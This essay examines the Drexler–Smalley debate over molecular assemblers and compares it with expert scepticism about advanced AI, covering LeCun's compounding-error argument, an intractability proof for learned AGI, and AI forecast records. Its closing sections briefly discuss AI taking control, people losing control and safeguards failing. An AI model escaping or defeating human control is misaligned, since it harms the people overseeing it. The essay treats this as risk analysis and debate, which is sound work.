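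It would be difficult to count how often scientists' claims of impossibility prove correct, because people remember the overturned claims and forget the correct ones. Lord Kelvin's dismissal of heavier-than-air flight is famous, but few people record the occasions on which a physicist correctly told an inventor that his perpetual-motion machine would not run. Suppose scientists reject 1,000 proposals as impossible and are right about 950 of them. Later writers retell 40 of the 50 mistakes, because those stories end with a working machine, but only 10 of the correct rejections. Their readers would find the scientists wrong in 40 of 50 cases, or 80 per cent, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

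The real figure is unknown, and it surely depends on the kind of claim. The claim that perpetual motion is impossible rests on a law that covers every possible design. Smalley had no such law, so his claim was the riskier kind, in which an expert considers some ways of doing a thing and finds that none works. A commenter in the online discussion *Justifiable Erroneous Scientific Pessimism* gives an example of such a claim failing. People doubted that graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, would be useful, and the commenter thinks this was inexcusable because they had forgotten that the sheet could lie on a backing. Smalley made a similar mistake in his 2001 article when he assumed that every atom near the reaction needs its own finger.

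"I cannot see how" is therefore only as strong as the search behind it. Suppose an outsider starts out thinking there is an even chance that a workable design exists. An expert who would find such a design nine times out of ten looks and finds nothing. The chance that one exists falls to

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5) ≈ 9 per cent.

If the expert has barely looked, and would have found it only one time in five, the chance falls only to

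(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5) ≈ 44 per cent.

Smalley knew his chemistry, but he seems not to have studied the designs he was ruling out. Outsiders should therefore have treated his failure to see how the designs could work as weaker evidence than they would normally expect from a Nobel laureate.

The argument "I cannot see why not" has a different weakness. Drexler had searched hard for obstacles, but only on paper, and many obstacles appear only when somebody builds the thing. His factory also had to meet many requirements at once. If there were twenty independent requirements, each with a 95 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. An engineer could therefore find no reason for any single part to fail and still probably end up with a machine that does not run.

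### Two standards of feasibility

Bueno thinks the two men could not settle their argument because they meant different things by "possible". In Drexler's exploratory engineering, a design counts as possible if it breaks no known physical law, even if nobody has yet worked out how to build it. Smalley wanted effects that someone could produce and control in a laboratory. On Bueno's reading, Smalley would not call a design possible even in theory until somebody had dealt with the practical details.

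Bueno calls this incommensurability, a term from the philosophy of science for rival views that share no standard for judging them. He finds it in the theories Smalley and Drexler used, their concepts of an assembler and their methods, so each man's case could meet his own standard without meeting the other's.

Bueno exaggerates the gap between the two men, though. He describes Drexler's assembler as mechanical and Smalley's as chemical, but Drexler's second letter discusses reactants, catalysis and transition-state theory, the standard account of how fast reactions go. Bueno concedes in a note that the division is "a bit rough". Both men accepted the same chemistry, and once Smalley had allowed a short list of workable reactions, they disagreed about how long the list was. Experiments can provide evidence about that, whatever either man means by "possible".

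Bueno's own solution also depends on laboratory work. He adapts a scheme from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who held that scientists who disagree about some of their aims, methods and theories can use the ones they share to judge the rest. Drexler and Smalley differed on all three, so Bueno adds instruments to the list. Both men agreed that nobody could build or control an assembler without suitable microscopes. From this, Bueno argues that Smalley was entitled to ask for detectable results, and that Smalley's overall approach looks more adequate than Drexler's. He adds that this does not make Smalley's criticisms of the assembler correct.

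Drexler accepted that people would need instruments to build an assembler. Bueno needs a stronger claim, that people need instrumental results before they can judge an assembler possible, and Drexler's concession does not commit him to it. Such a rule favours the sceptic about any machine that nobody has started to build. Bueno notes that most chemists would side with Smalley because they share his values and methods, so a vote among chemists would not be neutral. Microscope experiments did later overturn the general form of the finger objections, but in 2003 the demand for results could show only that Drexler had none.

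Exploratory engineering has a respectable precedent. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an analysis of space travel by rocket, decades before anyone could build one that reached space. His analysis would have failed a test that required laboratory results. Drexler compared his own studies to calculations of spaceflight before Sputnik and of nuclear chain reactions before the Manhattan Project. But these examples have the same bias as the stories about Kelvin, because Tsiolkovsky is famous only because rockets work, and few people remember the careful paper designs that came to nothing.

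Chemical & Engineering News made the disagreement look starker than it was. Kaplan and Radin (2011), in *Bounding an emerging technology*, treat the letters as part of a struggle over whose research counted as nanotechnology and who could speak for the field, with funding and legislation at stake. By the time of the letters, Smalley's colleagues were using Drexler's word "nanotechnology" for quite different work. Kaplan and Radin class the magazine among "para-scientific media", publications with close ties to scientific journals that also address a wider readership. They argue that people in these media enlisted the two men to help turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed camps.

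In his introduction, Baum asked whether devices that position molecules "in almost any environment" were physically possible. That question calls for a yes or no, and it sets a harder test than Drexler's factory would have to pass, because the factory's machinery controls its own surroundings. Neither Smalley's nor Drexler's letters took the intermediate view that a few such reactions might work and that nobody yet knew how many.

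### What reviewers made of it

Drexler got something like the review he wanted, but never one devoted to his designs. *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004), by the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, came out eight months after the letters and dealt mainly with other matters, such as the safety of nanoparticles. It dismissed molecular manufacturing on the ground that the peer-reviewed literature offered "no evidence of the possibility of such nanoscale machines".

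Open Philanthropy later examined the basis for that verdict in an overview published as GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, and found that only two pages of the Royal Society report touched on the subject. Those pages cited the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix, and the opinion of Whitesides, and they seemed to be about the mobile assemblers of 1986. Anyone who counted the Royal Society as a second opinion in Smalley's favour was therefore partly counting Smalley twice. The remark about the literature is also odd, because Drexler's April letter cites his 1995 paper on molecular manufacturing in *Philosophical Transactions*, the Royal Society's own journal. The remark may have referred to experimental evidence, of which there was very little.

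The American review, the National Academy of Sciences' *A Matter of Size* (2006), was more detailed. Congress had asked only whether molecular self-assembly was feasible for making materials and devices. The committee said it was, since manufacturers already used it for both. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a fatal mistake grows with the number of parts, and complicated products need something more. This led the committee to discuss Drexler's proposal for about four pages.

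The committee members did not identify a specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. They wrote that a factory for large objects would need very few errors, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and that he had offered technical arguments for all of these. But they had no experiments on the key ideas. Calculating that a structure would be stable does not show how to make it, and they concluded that the range of reactions, the error rates, the speed and the efficiency "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". They compared the work to Tsiolkovsky's on rockets and to studies of space elevators, which nobody has built. They recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

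They also reported that most scientists and engineers in the field thought it too early to predict what such systems could ultimately do. That view supports neither Smalley's "never" nor Drexler's claim that reliable, fast mechanosynthesis already followed from known principles.

Open Philanthropy's staff reached a similar position in June 2015. They found no scientific consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing was feasible even in principle, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. They had not weighed the technical arguments themselves, and relied on the two official reports and a few interviews, including ones with Drexler, Phoenix, Jones and Moriarty. The interviewees generally thought some form of the technology was plausible in principle, but disagreed about materials, methods and dates. None of them suggested that the 2003 letters had settled the matter.

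## Comparisons with expert scepticism about advanced AI

Writers who compare nanotechnology with AI often treat Drexler's assemblers as a warning about exciting, detailed visions that are never realised. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?* develops this comparison at length. Its author, who studied nanotechnology in India in the early 2010s, first sided with Drexler but reluctantly came to think Smalley had a point. According to the essay, President Clinton launched the National Nanotechnology Initiative by quoting the physicist Richard Feynman on arranging atoms "one by one". The successful products came from chemistry instead, such as the quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines.

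The author calls the public picture of a technology its metaphor, and argues that nanotechnology's metaphor failed while the research succeeded. AI research might be less likely to survive the failure of its own metaphor, the humanlike mind, which has been part of the field's name since the 1950s. Investors have also staked at least ten times the roughly $45 billion that the US government has spent on nanotechnology. The author does not predict that AI will fail.

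Quantum dots and vaccines show that ordinary chemistry was the quicker route to useful products, but treating them as evidence that a machine cannot position molecules gives Smalley too much credit. Microscopes have since positioned molecules on a small scale.

In *For FAI* (the initials stand for "friendly AI"), a contributor to LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, objected to stories in which a superhuman AI takes over the world by inventing assemblers. The contributor, who designs new materials for a living, could think of many objections to assemblers but very few to superhuman AI, and worried that physicists who rejected the first would dismiss the second too. The combination is also less probable than either technology alone, even if the extra detail makes the story more vivid. A commenter who turned 27 the year *Engines of Creation* came out complained that nobody held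 Drexler to account for his promises from the 1980s, including medicine that would overtake ageing.

Other warnings about eminent scientists who dismiss a technology too soon take their examples from nuclear physics. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on Ernest Rutherford, who declared that nobody would ever extract useful energy from atoms less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The physicist Michael Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy telling President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Nielsen says he has met many people who dismiss the dangers of AI without having seriously tried to understand the best arguments for them. Smalley's letters to Drexler fit this description, though Nielsen does not mention him. Nielsen also says that people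 who argue AI is dangerous often write with too much confidence and tend to confuse a plausible story with a fact.

### Impossible, distant or harmless

A sceptic may think that advanced AI is impossible, that it is far off, or that it would not be dangerous. Smalley's authority as a chemist was relevant to the claim that assemblers are impossible, so his mistakes are little help in judging sceptics who accept that advanced AI can exist.

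Most of the sceptics whom Slate Star Codex found in the press said that nobody was near human-level AI and that there was no obvious path to it. Others deny the danger. *Munk AI debate*, a commentary on a public debate, reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejected any existential risk in the foreseeable future. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that there was no such risk because people would solve the problem.

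LeCun also accepts that machines will "eventually surpass human intelligence in all domains where humans are intelligent" (quoted in *yann lecun on agi and ai safety*). His best-known claim of impossibility is therefore about one way of building AI, using language models that write text piece by piece, and not about machine intelligence in general.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith come closer to Smalley's "never", arguing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across many kinds of task, is mathematically impossible. They hold that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, with or without computers. They dismiss rising test scores on the grounds that some answers leak into the training data, some tests are badly made, and developers tune their systems to the tests. Leaked answers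 cannot explain how AI solves mathematical problems that nobody had solved before. But mathematics is a closed world with fixed rules, and their main claim concerns open-ended surroundings, where past patterns may not hold. Success in mathematics therefore does not refute that claim, though it removes one reason to think the progress is an illusion.

### LeCun's compounding errors

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each choice depends on the tokens already written. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attribute to a 2023 LinkedIn post by LeCun the argument that this dooms such models to fail at long outputs. If the model has a chance e of going wrong at each step, its chance of getting through n steps without an error is

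(1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1 per cent and 1,000 steps, this gives

0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004,

or about one chance in 23,000. On this calculation, a model that is nearly always right about the next word would almost never produce a correct document of any length.

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every step carries the same risk, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects them. Some evidence suggests that earlier errors make later ones more likely. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (2024) found that models often got the last digit of an answer wrong when they wrote the whole answer themselves, but did better when given the correct earlier digits. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) builds a formal analysis on the same concern, that after one mistake the model bases everything that follows on faulty text.

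Correction changes the result enormously. Suppose the model notices and repairs 99 of every 100 mistakes. The rate of lasting errors falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the chance of a correct result after 1,000 steps becomes

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Some steps also matter more than others. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of the tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If serious mistakes can happen only at those tokens, a 1,000-token answer has 90 places where it can fail. With a 1 per cent chance of error at each and no correction, the chance of success is 0.99⁹⁰, or about 40 per cent. They suspect that the number of crucial tokens grows more slowly than the text, because even a long argument depends on a limited number of decisions. They concede that nobody has yet measured all the quantities in their model together.

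Repeated attempts also help. Arbuzov and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model answered each question several times and the researchers took the most common answer, which raised its score on a set of mathematical word problems by 17.9 percentage points. This works when the attempts contain different mistakes, but not when the model lacks a fact and makes the same mistake every time.

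By 2026 models were completing tasks that would be practically impossible under LeCun's formula if the error rate were anywhere near 1 per cent. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that in April 2026 the best models reached an 80 per cent success rate on tasks that take a person three hours, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. If a model writes 10,000 tokens during such a task, the formula implies about one lasting error per 45,000 tokens. Todd also reports that by October AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, where a single wrong step can ruin a proof.

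The formula still explains why long tasks are harder than short ones, but it does not show that the method must fail. Arbuzov and colleagues do not discuss Smalley, but his argument about degrees of freedom had a similar flaw. He assumed that a machine had to control every movement of the atoms, much as LeCun assumed that no error could be corrected.

The same formula is currently a more serious problem for mechanosynthesis, because researchers have shown only limited ways to repair mistakes.

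### A theorem about learning from people

The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij, with Guest and other colleagues, makes a more formal argument in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They set out to prove that building humanlike AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that nobody could finish it except in small cases. They accept that human thought is a kind of computation, and therefore that a suitable program exists, but they deny that anyone could find it by machine learning in a realistic time.

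They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has every advantage. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. Her data contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program no longer than some limit K, and the standard it must meet is very low:

chance of a humanlike response ≥ chance level + ε(n).

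If people might respond to a situation in 10 of 1,000 possible ways, guessing succeeds 1 per cent of the time, and her program only has to beat that by a small margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the situation's description. The margin may shrink as n increases, but no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. She does not have to succeed every time she tries.

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara had already shown to be intractable. The problem provides examples of inputs with yes-or-no answers and guarantees that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The task is to determine which is true. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on these examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat guessing, she would know that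 a perfect predictor exists, and if repeated attempts failed, she would know that none exists. Her method would then solve an intractable problem quickly, so van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no such method exists. They call today's AI systems "decoys" and say that claims of inevitable AGI in the foreseeable future are false.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that D changes its meaning partway through. D describes human behaviour in the story about Dr Ingenia, but in the proof it can be almost any distribution from which a computer can efficiently draw examples. These include the outputs of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can practically learn the rule from examples. The proof therefore shows that no fast method can learn every such distribution, which computer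 scientists already knew, but it does not show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases.

Guerzhoy tests the proof by replacing "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet". The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would show that learning to label those photographs is intractable, yet neural networks learned to do it years ago. It would also rule out learning to tell dark images from bright ones. The networks succeeded because photographs have a structure that suits how they learn. A repaired proof would need to define humanlike behaviour mathematically and show that no learning method could exploit the structure of that behaviour. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved AGI intractable, not that anyone will build it.

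Guerzhoy does not mention Smalley either, but Richard Jones answered Smalley in the same way. He pointed out that the argument about uncontrolled atoms would rule out ordinary chemistry in a flask. In both cases, an argument against a machine nobody had built would also rule out something people already did.

Van Rooij and colleagues reply to impressive AI systems that anyone who finds one very humanlike has not tested it critically enough. This makes their conclusion hard to challenge with results, and it also limits the conclusion to humanlike AI. A machine can solve an open problem in mathematics without behaving like a person, so even a sound theorem about imitating people would not rule out powerful AI of a less humanlike kind.

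### Working machines and divided experts

Scepticism about advanced AI differs from Smalley's most clearly in the evidence available to test it. Nobody has built an assembler, so outsiders in 2003 had to judge a design on paper. AI systems exist, and anyone can give them a task and count the failures. A sceptic who says today that a model cannot do something may be proved wrong within months.

Arguments about how superhuman AI would behave still resemble exploratory engineering, in that people are reasoning about a machine they cannot yet examine. Nielsen says this debate is still at the stage of toy models, and compares it to early climate science. Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about whether human emissions would warm the planet because they trusted different simple models. Satisfactory climate models began to appear only in the 1950s and 1960s.

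The balance of authority is different too. Smalley was a Nobel laureate arguing with an engineer who had few independent supporters among scientists. In AI, winners of the Turing Award, the field's highest honour, disagree with each other in public, so anyone who quotes only one of them is also choosing an answer. Nielsen quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who also has a Nobel Prize, warning that AI could take control, and Yoshua Bengio putting the chance of catastrophe at around 20 per cent. LeCun, who also won the Turing Award, calls such fears "preposterous".

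Newspapers kept quoting the same few AI researchers who did not take the danger seriously, so Slate Star Codex compiled a list of prominent researchers who did. The list disproved the claim that only outsiders were worried, but it could not show who was right. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, argue that much of the disagreement about AI's long-term effects rests on beliefs about history and technological change, which technical training does not settle. They note that Hinton has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and described himself as "mildly depressed". They want to broaden who counts as an expert. That is reasonable for questions about society's distant future, but forecasts with dates can be checked against events.

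### How the forecasts have done

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored about 18 months of AI forecasts and found that most had been too cautious. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that a reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have done well.

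Todd also underestimated AI progress. In August 2025 he expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September of that year. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had put the chance of this happening by the end of 2027 at 7 per cent.

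Bold forecasts have also failed. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked their own scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, later revised up to about 75 per cent. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an unsigned website, lists one success among five settled predictions. The failures include Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, so its tally does not represent forecasters in general.

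Todd's evidence is stronger, but it covers a short period, and many of his examples have a common cause. If AI improves faster than people expect, forecasts of test scores, task lengths and revenue will all be too low, so these errors are closer to one large mistake about the pace of progress than to many separate ones. Most forecasters had also correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that there has been none.

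This record is a good reason to distrust confident claims that an AI capability is decades away, but it is weak evidence about assemblers. In 1986 Drexler predicted that assemblers would arrive within ten to fifty years, and none has been built in the forty years since.

### Why capability does not settle danger

People who predicted both rapid progress and catastrophe have so far been right mainly about the progress. A catastrophe would also require that someone misuse the technology or that people lose control of it, and that the available safeguards fail. Suppose two people each give superhuman AI an even chance of arriving by some date. One thinks it would lead to catastrophe one time in ten, and the other eight times in ten. Their overall estimates are

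0.5 × 0.1 = 5 per cent and 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent.

If rapid progress convinces both that superhuman AI is certain to arrive by then, their estimates rise to 10 and 80 per cent. Both should be more worried than before, but they disagree as much as ever about how dangerous the technology is, and they cannot settle that disagreement with test scores in mathematics.

Progress weakens reassurances that rely on advanced AI being far off. Nielsen quotes one from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared fears of extinction to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. LeCun is confident that people will keep AI under control, but that depends on how well the control methods work, and faster progress could leave less time to develop them. Nielsen thinks control would not be enough, because even an obedient AI could help a small group design a devastating weapon.

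In the nanotechnology debate, too, building the machine would not necessarily lead to disaster. If Drexler is right that molecular factories need no self-replicating robots, a working factory would refute Smalley's "never" without making grey goo more likely.
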